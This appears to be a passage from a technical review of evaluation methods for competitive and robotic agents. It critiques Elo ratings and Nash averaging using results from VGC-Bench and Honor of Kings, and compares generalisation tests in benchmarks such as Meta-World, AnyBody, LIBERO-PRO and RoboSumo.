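P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, or a win rate of 91%. After each match, a player's rating changes by K × (result − prediction), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. K sets how far one match can move a rating and is normally 16 or 32. The alternative is to fit all the ratings to all the results at once, usually with the closely related Bradley–Terry model, as Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues do for chess.

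Both methods assume that one number per player is enough, which means that odds must multiply. If A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) prove that Elo ratings can reproduce a table of win rates exactly only if the odds multiply this way for every trio of players.

The three VGC-Bench agents that beat each other in a cycle are far from meeting this condition. FP beat BCFP, which began by imitating people, 83–17. BCFP beat DO 83–17, and DO beat FP 62–38.

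Angliss and colleagues convert each win rate into the rating difference it implies, then find the ratings that best fit these differences. Each 83–17 result implies a difference of 275 points, and the 62–38 result implies 85. On a single scale, the three differences around the cycle would have to add up to zero, but they add up to about 636. The best fit to these three agents alone puts FP 63 points above BCFP and BCFP 63 above DO. It predicts that FP beats DO about 67% of the time, but FP won 38%.

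In the published ratings, which cover eleven agents, BCFP is first with 1768 and FP third with 1717, even though FP beat BCFP 83–17. BCFP gained its lead against other opponents. It won 94 of 100 games against a scripted bot that always picks the most powerful move, while FP won 52. Removing that bot, or adding several more like it, would change the difference between the two ratings, so an Elo rating depends on the pool of opponents much as a mean does.

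### The Honor of Kings ratings

Wei and colleagues recommend Elo ratings to guard against agents that overfit to one opponent. They trained model A against the scripted bot, then trained model B against a frozen copy of A. B won all its matches against A. A won 91% of its matches against the bot and B won 81%, though the paper's text gives B's figure as 91% in one place. The published ratings are 2372 for A, 1186 for B and 0 for the bot. Wei and colleagues argue that these ratings reflect the models' relative ability better than the matches between A and B do.

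They describe the results as showing a lack of transitivity, but there is no cycle. B beats A and both beat the bot, so the order B, A, bot agrees with all three pairings. The results do break the rule that odds multiply. A beats the bot at about 10 to 1 and B always beats A, so B should beat the bot at far more than 10 to 1, but it does so at only about 4 to 1.

A rating fitted to these results alone would rank B first. With 100 matches per pairing, B has 181 wins, A has 91 and the bot has 28. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that fitted Elo ratings reproduce each player's total wins, so if everyone plays the same schedule, the player with the most wins gets the highest rating. The fitted ratings are about 520 for B, 208 for A and 0 for the bot. A would be rated above B only if the two played each other less than a tenth as often as each played the bot, and then by at most about 150 points.

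The size of the published ratings is also hard to explain. A's lead of 2372 points means the bot should beat A about once in 850,000 matches, but it won 9 in 100. The order must therefore come from other matches or from the way the ratings were updated. Other matches are a likely source, since Wei and colleagues rated "all the models". If the pool included a chain of intermediate models, each beating the one before, the differences could add up to thousands of points.

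The update procedure could also have contributed, because Wei and colleagues set K to 200, which is large enough that the order of the matches can decide the ranking. Suppose A, B and the bot all start at 0, then B beats A, A beats the bot, and the bot beats B. A finishes at 28 and B at −58. If the same matches happen in the opposite order, with the same results, A finishes at −30 and B at 58.

*OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) rates agents on 300 chess games. To limit the effect of game order on the ratings, it shuffles the games into 1,000 random orders and averages the final ratings. Fitting all the results at once avoids the effect.

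The spread of B's results is better evidence for Wei and colleagues' suspicion about B. The standard deviation of its win rate against the bot was 25 percentage points, compared with 3 for A. If each measurement used about 98 matches, as in their other tests, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4 points for B and 3 for A. So B's ability to beat the bot seems to have varied a lot, perhaps between training runs. The win rates against the bot, with their spreads, support A more clearly than the ratings do.

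### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose a score that can handle cycles and is unaffected by duplicates. Nash averaging takes four steps:

1. Convert each win rate p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). An even matchup becomes 0, and swapping the players changes only the sign.
2. Treat the table as a game in which two people each secretly pick an agent. The first person's payoff is the log-odds of their agent beating the other one. They may also pick at random, with any probabilities they like.
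3. Find the equilibrium, the set of probabilities that no other choice beats on average. If there are several, take the most evenly spread one, which is always unique.
4. Score each agent by its average log-odds against opponents drawn with those probabilities.

For the Pokémon cycle, the log-odds are 1.59 for each 83–17 result and 0.49 for the 62–38 result. In a cycle of three, each agent's probability is proportional to the log-odds between the other two. FP and DO therefore get about 43% each (1.59/3.67), and BCFP gets about 13% (0.49/3.67). FP's score is 0.13 × 1.59 − 0.43 × 0.49, which is zero apart from rounding error. The other two also score zero, so Nash averaging gives a three-way tie, which is reasonable because each agent beats one rival and loses to the other.

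In the paper's example of how duplicates affect scores, agents A, B and C form a cycle in which each wins 99% of its games against the next, so all three have the same average log-odds of winning. Adding an exact copy of C raises B's average to 1.15, because B beats C, and lowers A's to −1.15, because A loses to C. Nash averaging splits C's one-third probability between the two copies, so every agent still scores zero.

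When one agent beats all the others, the equilibrium puts all the probability on it. Nash averaging would therefore also put B first in the Honor of Kings example. (The 100% would need a small adjustment first, because its log-odds are infinite.)

The method can also score agents on tasks such as the cells of a matchup grid. One person picks an agent, and the other picks the tasks on which that agent will do badly. Balduzzi and colleagues applied this to 20 agents, including a human player, on 54 Atari games. The human tied for first place, and the researchers concluded that the usual average favours games that suit current agents.

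Balduzzi and colleagues call Nash averaging "a harsh master" because it takes an adversarial view, and they admit that it takes control away from the user. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that it may judge agents on just a few tasks even when there is plenty of data on others. Because Nash averaging ignores copies, it also can't give important tasks more weight. If most opponents really do play like Zangief, the score won't reflect that.

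The score still depends on which agents are in the pool. VGC-Bench's plain self-play agent won 95 of 100 games against DO and would beat the 43–13–43 mixture on average, so adding it to the pool would break the three-way tie.

Small changes in the data can also have large effects. In another of the paper's examples, the equilibrium splits the probability equally between two of three agents. If one of those two improves even slightly further, it gets all the probability, and the third agent's score falls from 0 to −1.5. With 100 games per pair, luck could easily cause such a change, so a Nash average needs an uncertainty interval as much as a win rate does.

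### Newer methods

Most recent work on this problem concerns language models, but the mathematics also applies to competitive reinforcement learning. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to games with any number of players, whose interests need not be opposed. In a two-player zero-sum game, its ratings differ from the Nash averages only by a constant.

The extension is useful because it lets a third player choose the test. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) uses two players who choose models and a third who chooses prompts and earns more when the prompt separates the models. In a matchup grid, the third player could choose the characters. The paper also simulates how a rating can distort development. When each new model had to have the highest Elo rating so far, the models increasingly specialised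 in whichever skill the prompts over-represented.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues apply a rating of this type to Werewolf, where eight players have secret roles. The rating splits each model's score by role. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a negative contribution as the Seer. A similar split by controlled character would show which heroes an agent plays badly in games like Honor of Kings.

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, address the sudden jumps. A maximal lottery is almost the same as the equilibrium in Nash averaging, but it uses win margins instead of log-odds. They show that a small change in who votes can change this lottery greatly. Their robust version chooses the mixture with the best worst-case result across groups. On votes from the LMArena leaderboard, grouped by the language of the prompt, the standard lottery put all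 the probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one divided it among four models. With held-out opponents as the groups, the same calculation would favour agents that do reasonably well against every kind of opponent.

Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, replace the single ranking with a separate equilibrium for each context, and report the set of agents that have positive probability in it. If the context is the controlled character, the result is a list of the best agents for each character. This is harder to report as a headline number, but closer to what someone choosing an agent needs to know.

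### What a report should state

None of these methods can recover information that the researchers left out. A reader can recalculate most scores from a paper that gives:

- the full table of wins and games for every cell, with training and held-out cells marked
- the number of training runs, and how much the results vary between them
- the reference used for each cell's difficulty, with raw and corrected gaps side by side
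- the weights or threshold behind any summary, and whether the researchers fixed them in advance
- for ratings, the complete pool of players, the number of matches per pair and the fitting method, including K and the match order if the ratings change after each match

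## Comparison with single-agent robot manipulation benchmarks

Ratings and corrected gaps are needed largely because a win rate depends on the opponent. Robot manipulation benchmarks mostly avoid this problem because success at a task such as opening a drawer can be judged without an opponent. They also test generalisation, usually by giving one simulated arm new tasks or moving the objects. When Wei and colleagues introduced Honor of Kings Arena, they argued that such tests don't measure generalisation across controlled characters.

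### One arm, many tasks

*Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) contains 50 tasks for a simulated Sawyer arm, such as opening a door or closing a drawer. An action is four numbers, which set how far the gripper moves in each of three directions and how hard it squeezes. Success usually means getting an object within a small distance of its goal, such as 5 cm.

Object or goal positions vary within each task. Yu and colleagues point out that without this variation, a policy could memorise that anything in one place is a door and anything in another is a drawer.

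Meta-World's ML1 level uses a single task, with 50 arrangements of object and goal for training and another 50 held out for testing. ML10 and ML45 have 10 and 45 training tasks, and each holds out five others. The ML tests aren't zero-shot, because the agent may practise briefly on a new task before it is scored. MT10 and MT50 hold out no tasks, so they only measure whether one policy can learn many tasks at once.

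Yu and colleagues tested three methods designed to adapt quickly. MAML learns starting weights that a few training steps can adapt to a new task. RL² uses a network whose memory lasts across episodes, and PEARL learns to summarise its experience of a task.

| Method | ML10, training tasks | ML10, held-out tasks | ML45, training tasks | ML45, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 44.4% | 31.6% | 40.7% | 39.9% |
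| RL² | 86.9% | 35.8% | 70.0% | 33.3% |
| PEARL | 23.2% | 13.0% | 14.5% | 22.0% |

On ML45, RL² has a generalisation gap of 37 points and MAML has almost none, but mainly because MAML learned so few of its training tasks. Their held-out scores are close, and with only five held-out tasks, mastering one more would add 20 points. The figures are averages of maximum success rates, so they somewhat overstate performance.

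*RLBench* (James, Ma and colleagues, 2019) has 100 tasks for a simulated Franka Panda arm, 90 for training and 10 for testing. Each task has variations, which usually change the target object or its colour, and each variation can have any number of episodes, which change the objects' positions. The system sees 1, 5 or 20 demonstrations of a new task and then has to perform it in new arrangements. James and colleagues proposed this test as a challenge for others and did not run it themselves.

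McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+* that Meta-World's reward functions had been replaced without documentation, and that researchers had then compared results across the two versions. The method PaCo solved 26.2% of MT10 with the old rewards and 73.6% with the new ones. The revised release includes both sets of rewards and adds task sets with 25 training tasks, but still uses only the Sawyer arm. McLean and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks should vary the robot's body as well.

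### The fixed-action-space criticism

Wei and colleagues object that the agent in Meta-World and RLBench always controls the same arm with the same actions. A high score therefore doesn't show how well the method would learn to control something else, such as a pair of simulated legs. For this reason, they compare only the opponent axis to Meta-World.

The criticism that Meta-World and RLBench have a "fixed action space" must be about the effects of actions rather than their format, because Honor of Kings Arena also uses the same buttons for every hero. The criticism is correct for Meta-World, where the same four numbers command the same gripper movement in all 50 tasks. It is also correct for RLBench's proposed challenge, but not for its software, which lets users replace the arm with one line of code.

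Changing the opponent is less like changing the task in Meta-World. A new Meta-World task changes the goal, while a new opponent changes what the agent must overcome to reach the same goal. Opponents also respond to the agent's strategy, whereas objects such as drawers don't. But a held-out manipulation task can require a kind of movement that the agent has never practised, which may be a bigger change than swapping one marksman for another. The Arena therefore doesn't test everything that Meta-World does.

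Wei and colleagues mention one exception, the *robosuite* simulator (Zhu, Wong and colleagues, 2020). It has seven robot models and nine tasks, six for a single arm and three for two arms. Wei and colleagues say the Arena differs from it in having many competitive settings.

But changing the arm in robosuite doesn't necessarily change what the actions do, so the benchmark is less of an exception than it looks. With one type of controller, the policy outputs a movement of the gripper and the controller calculates the force for each joint. "Two centimetres to the left" then means the same for the seven-joint Panda as for the six-joint UR5e. This controller works much like the translation table suggested earlier for a new hero's buttons. If the policy commands the joints directly, the same command can move the gripper quite differently on another arm.

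Zhu and colleagues also trained separate agents for the Panda and the Sawyer and didn't test either agent on the other arm. They recommend the Panda with gripper control for standard comparisons. A researcher could run a character-axis test in robosuite, but the published benchmark doesn't include one.

### Tests that change the robot's body

Robotics researchers call this kind of transfer cross-embodiment generalisation. *AnyBody* (Parakh, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct reply to the criticism. It tests policies on 18 types of robot, from simple sticks to models of commercial arms. The two tasks are reaching a point and pushing a block. The policy commands every joint, partly because controlling only the gripper would ignore collisions between the rest of the arm and its surroundings.

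There are three levels of novelty:

- **Interpolation:** the robot has a familiar structure but new proportions. For example, the policy trains on ten rescaled Pandas and is tested on the original.
- **Composition:** the parts are familiar but the combination is new, much like a held-out cell whose row and column both appear in training.
- **Extrapolation:** the structure itself is new. In the hardest case, the policy trains on nine arms and is tested on a tenth, the WidowX.

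A test robot's novelty, unlike a game character's, can be estimated in advance. Parakh and colleagues do this by comparing numerical descriptions of the robots' bodies. The test robot's average similarity to the training robots is 0.76–0.80 for interpolation, 0.47–0.49 for composition and 0.42–0.45 for extrapolation. By this measure, the test robots for composition and extrapolation are almost equally far from the training robots.

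The policy also receives these descriptions, as 48 numbers for each rigid part of the robot that give its shape, its position and how its joint moves. A policy could therefore in principle work out what an unfamiliar joint does before moving it. The Arena's observations include a hero's identity and the status of its skills, but Wei and colleagues list no similar description of what each skill does. A zero-shot failure with a new hero may therefore reflect missing information as well as poor generalisation.

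Generalisation was nearly perfect for a simple arm with new proportions. The best policy scored 64 on its training bodies and 62 on an unseen one, on a scale where random actions score zero. Specialists, trained on one body each, scored 33 and 26. Parakh and colleagues suggest that training on many bodies makes learning more stable, so a specialist's score may not be the best possible.

On composition and extrapolation, policies trained on many robot bodies performed far worse than the specialists. Their success rate at pushing a block with the unseen WidowX was essentially 0%. Fine-tuning on the test robots for 30,000 steps helped, but they still performed worse than the specialists.

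As in *Hokoff*, both get the same total amount of experience, so a policy that trains on many bodies gets less practice with each. That could explain a modest shortfall but is unlikely to explain a score of zero.

*AnyBody* therefore answers the criticism for manipulation research as a whole, but not for Meta-World or RLBench. Parakh and colleagues acknowledge that it has only two basic tasks. *RoboMorpher* (2026) introduces a broader test, EmbodiBench, with 96 generated bodies and ten tabletop tasks.

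Larger robot models often learn from recordings of many different robots, but that doesn't show they can control new bodies. Parakh and colleagues note that the robots used to evaluate such models are usually in the training data too. Faynt's human replays caused the same problem in Melee.

### Memorisation without a change of body

A high score can be misleading even when the task involves only a single robot arm. LIBERO is a widely used benchmark with four sets of ten tasks. It is mostly used to test vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's movements. Many of these models learn by imitating demonstrations, so their results are better evidence about how to design tests than about reinforcement learning.

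Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO tests models on their training tasks, with barely visible changes in object positions. When they moved the objects further or altered the tasks, models that had scored above 90% fell to almost zero. The main exception was π0.5, which still succeeded 38% of the time on one of the four task sets with the objects moved.

The models' behaviour is better evidence of memorisation than the scores alone. When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, a model still reached to where the bottle normally stood and closed its gripper. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "xxx".

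*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates seven kinds of change, including the camera's position, the arm's starting pose and the wording of the instruction. The table compares two of the models tested there with two newer ones, ABot-M0 (from *RoboSeed*, 2026) and *ΔWAM* (2026).

| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | ABot-M0 | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO | 97.1% | 94.2% | 96.8% | 98.2% |
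| Camera moved | 59.7% | 15.8% | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Arm starts in a new pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 60.8% | 96.2% |
| Instruction reworded | 81.5% | 61.0% | 83.9% | 91.2% |

The four models score within 4 points of each other on the original benchmark but are 90 points apart when the starting pose changes. The newer models do much better overall, with ABot-M0 scoring 80.0% and ΔWAM 87.8% across all seven kinds of change, so the 2025 collapse in scores isn't typical of the best models now. Moving the camera still causes a large drop.

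OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell fairly little when instructions were reworded, largely because the model ignored them. Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction altogether, and in one of the four sets the success rate hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell nearly to zero because the model often performed the original task instead.

Competitive tests could use the same kind of check. If an agent plays the same way against every opponent, hiding the opponent's identity may not lower its win rate. To show that an agent uses the opponent's identity, testers need a matchup where the right response depends on it.

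None of these changes addresses the criticism by Wei and colleagues, because the robot's body stays the same throughout. A new starting pose puts the arm in an unfamiliar position but doesn't change how it works. The LIBERO results reveal a more basic problem, since a policy with a near-perfect score may still fail at the same task with the same arm when an object moves.

### How the two kinds of test compare

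| | Manipulation benchmarks | Competitive benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Tasks, object positions, camera and instructions; the body in *AnyBody* and EmbodiBench | The opponent's character and policy; the controlled character |
| Does it react to the agent? | Objects move when pushed but have no strategy | Yes, although a scripted bot reacts by fixed rules |
| Do the effects of actions change? | Not in Meta-World or LIBERO; yes in *AnyBody* | On the character axis, but not on the opponent axis |
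| What counts as success? | Reaching a fixed goal, such as an object within 5 cm of its target | Beating a particular opponent |
| How do designers control difficulty? | Time limits, the size of the change, and checks that each task is solvable | Opponent levels, balanced characters, and reference players |
| Cost | Test runs grow with the number of tasks, multiplied by the number of bodies if those vary too | Matchups grow with the square of the number of characters |

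A score is much easier to interpret when the goal is absolute. If an arm opens a door 80% of the time, we can understand that result without knowing how other agents did. Designers can also check separately that a task is possible. *Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Cross-Task Policy Guidance* (2025) reports that Meta-World's handwritten policies succeed more than 90% of the time on all 50 tasks when given 200 steps. Few competitive benchmarks have such a clear reference point, because the difficulty of a matchup depends on how well both sides play.

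Absolute scores still depend on rules such as the step limit. With a limit of 150 steps, the same handwritten policies exceeded a 90% success rate on only 42 tasks, and their success rate on a disassembly task was 50% instead of 91%. Researchers who use different limits can't compare their results directly.

Manipulation tests are also closer to the intended use than Honor of Kings is. People want robots to open doors and pick up objects, and the simulated arms are models of commercial products. A policy trained in simulation still might not work on a physical robot, and James and colleagues acknowledge that methods developed in simulation may do worse in the real world.

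The main advantage of competitive tests is that the opponent can search for weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues had to think of removing the bottle, and Fei and colleagues had to choose which seven things to change, but an exploiter found the ring trick in Go without anyone thinking of it first. Competitive tests are also easier to keep difficult. A stronger agent can become the next opponent, whereas someone has to write harder tasks once every policy scores close to 100% on a fixed set.

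Computing requirements depend more on the design than on the type of benchmark. McLean and colleagues needed about 6 hours to train on 10 Meta-World tasks and 25 hours for 50, using one graphics card. Zhu and colleagues report about two days for each robosuite run. Training the Diaochan agent takes about as long as the 10-task run, but uses many more processor cores.

*Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes a *LIBERO-PRO* procedure with 200 episodes for each combination of task set and type of change. Its 16 combinations take 3,200 episodes, while a full Honor of Kings grid takes 40,000 matches at 100 per cell. An evaluation on *LIBERO-Plus* can run each of the 10,030 variants just once, which is enough for averages but not for judging any single variant.

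### RoboSumo: different bodies in competition

*Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues, 2017) introduced RoboSumo, in which two simulated many-legged robots wrestle. A robot wins by pushing its opponent out of the ring or making the opponent's body touch the ground. Each robot has one of three bodies (Ant, Bug or Spider), which differ in the number and position of their legs and in how their joints bend.

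Some bodies were stronger than others, as some heroes are in Honor of Kings. Al-Shedivat and colleagues made the Ant and the Spider heavier until each pairing of bodies was almost even. Researchers can rarely adjust a commercial game this way, so they have to correct for imbalance afterwards. The pairings stay balanced only for policies about as good as those used to measure the balance, so a better Spider policy might make them uneven again.

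The agents trained against a pool of saved opponents and then faced three new ones, one for each body. They played 100 rounds of three episodes each, and the opponent became stronger each round. Agents using a method related to MAML usually improved their win rates within about 100 episodes, while those of other agents often fell. With more than 50 episodes per round, ordinary continued training was also enough to compete.

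This tests generalisation to new opponents, and mainly to their policies, since the training pool already included all three bodies. It doesn't test generalisation to a new controlled character, because every policy controlled only the body it had trained with.

The paper does include a test without an opponent in which the effects of actions change. A six-legged robot had to keep walking while two of its legs gradually lost all their strength over seven episodes. Of the 15 possible pairs of legs, Al-Shedivat and colleagues used 12 for training and held out three. By the sixth and seventh episodes, the agents that had learned to adapt moved much faster than the rest, and ordinary continued training was no better than not adapting.

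RoboSumo has different bodies and opponents in one environment, but the experiments change them separately. Weakening a pair of legs during a sumo match would test both changes at once. Comparing the result with that of a specialist trained on the weakened body would show how much of the drop in performance comes from failing to adapt.

### Do game results predict robot results?

Wei and colleagues use robots to explain why generalising across controlled characters matters, but they didn't test any robots. Their results therefore can't show that a method that generalises well to new heroes would also generalise well to new robot arms.

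Honor of Kings Arena and *AnyBody* both report that policies can fail badly with an unfamiliar body. This is weak evidence of a connection between the two, because policies also fail when someone moves a camera. It would be more useful to predict which methods fail least.

Meta-World and RoboSumo can be roughly compared because both test RL² against MAML or a close relative. In RoboSumo, the relative of MAML did better than RL², which was no better than an ordinary network with memory. In Meta-World, MAML did better on the held-out tasks of ML45, while RL² did better on those of ML10. When McLean and colleagues repeated the Meta-World tests with the newer rewards, they found no statistically significant difference between the two methods. The RoboSumo ranking therefore doesn't clearly hold in Meta-World. But the two versions of MAML aren't identical, and neither benchmark tested whether a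 policy could control a new body in competition.

Different methods are also likely to succeed on the two benchmarks. A policy can learn what a new hero's buttons do only by trying them or from earlier experience with that hero, whereas the effect of a new robot joint follows from the robot's geometry. A method that makes good use of a body description might therefore excel in *AnyBody* and gain nothing in the Arena. A method that learns quickly from the results of its own actions is more likely to help in both.

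Researchers could settle the question by training the same methods in both settings and checking whether methods with a larger corrected gap on new heroes also have a larger corrected gap on new robot bodies. They would need a fair number of methods, because with only six, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 to be unlikely to arise by chance.
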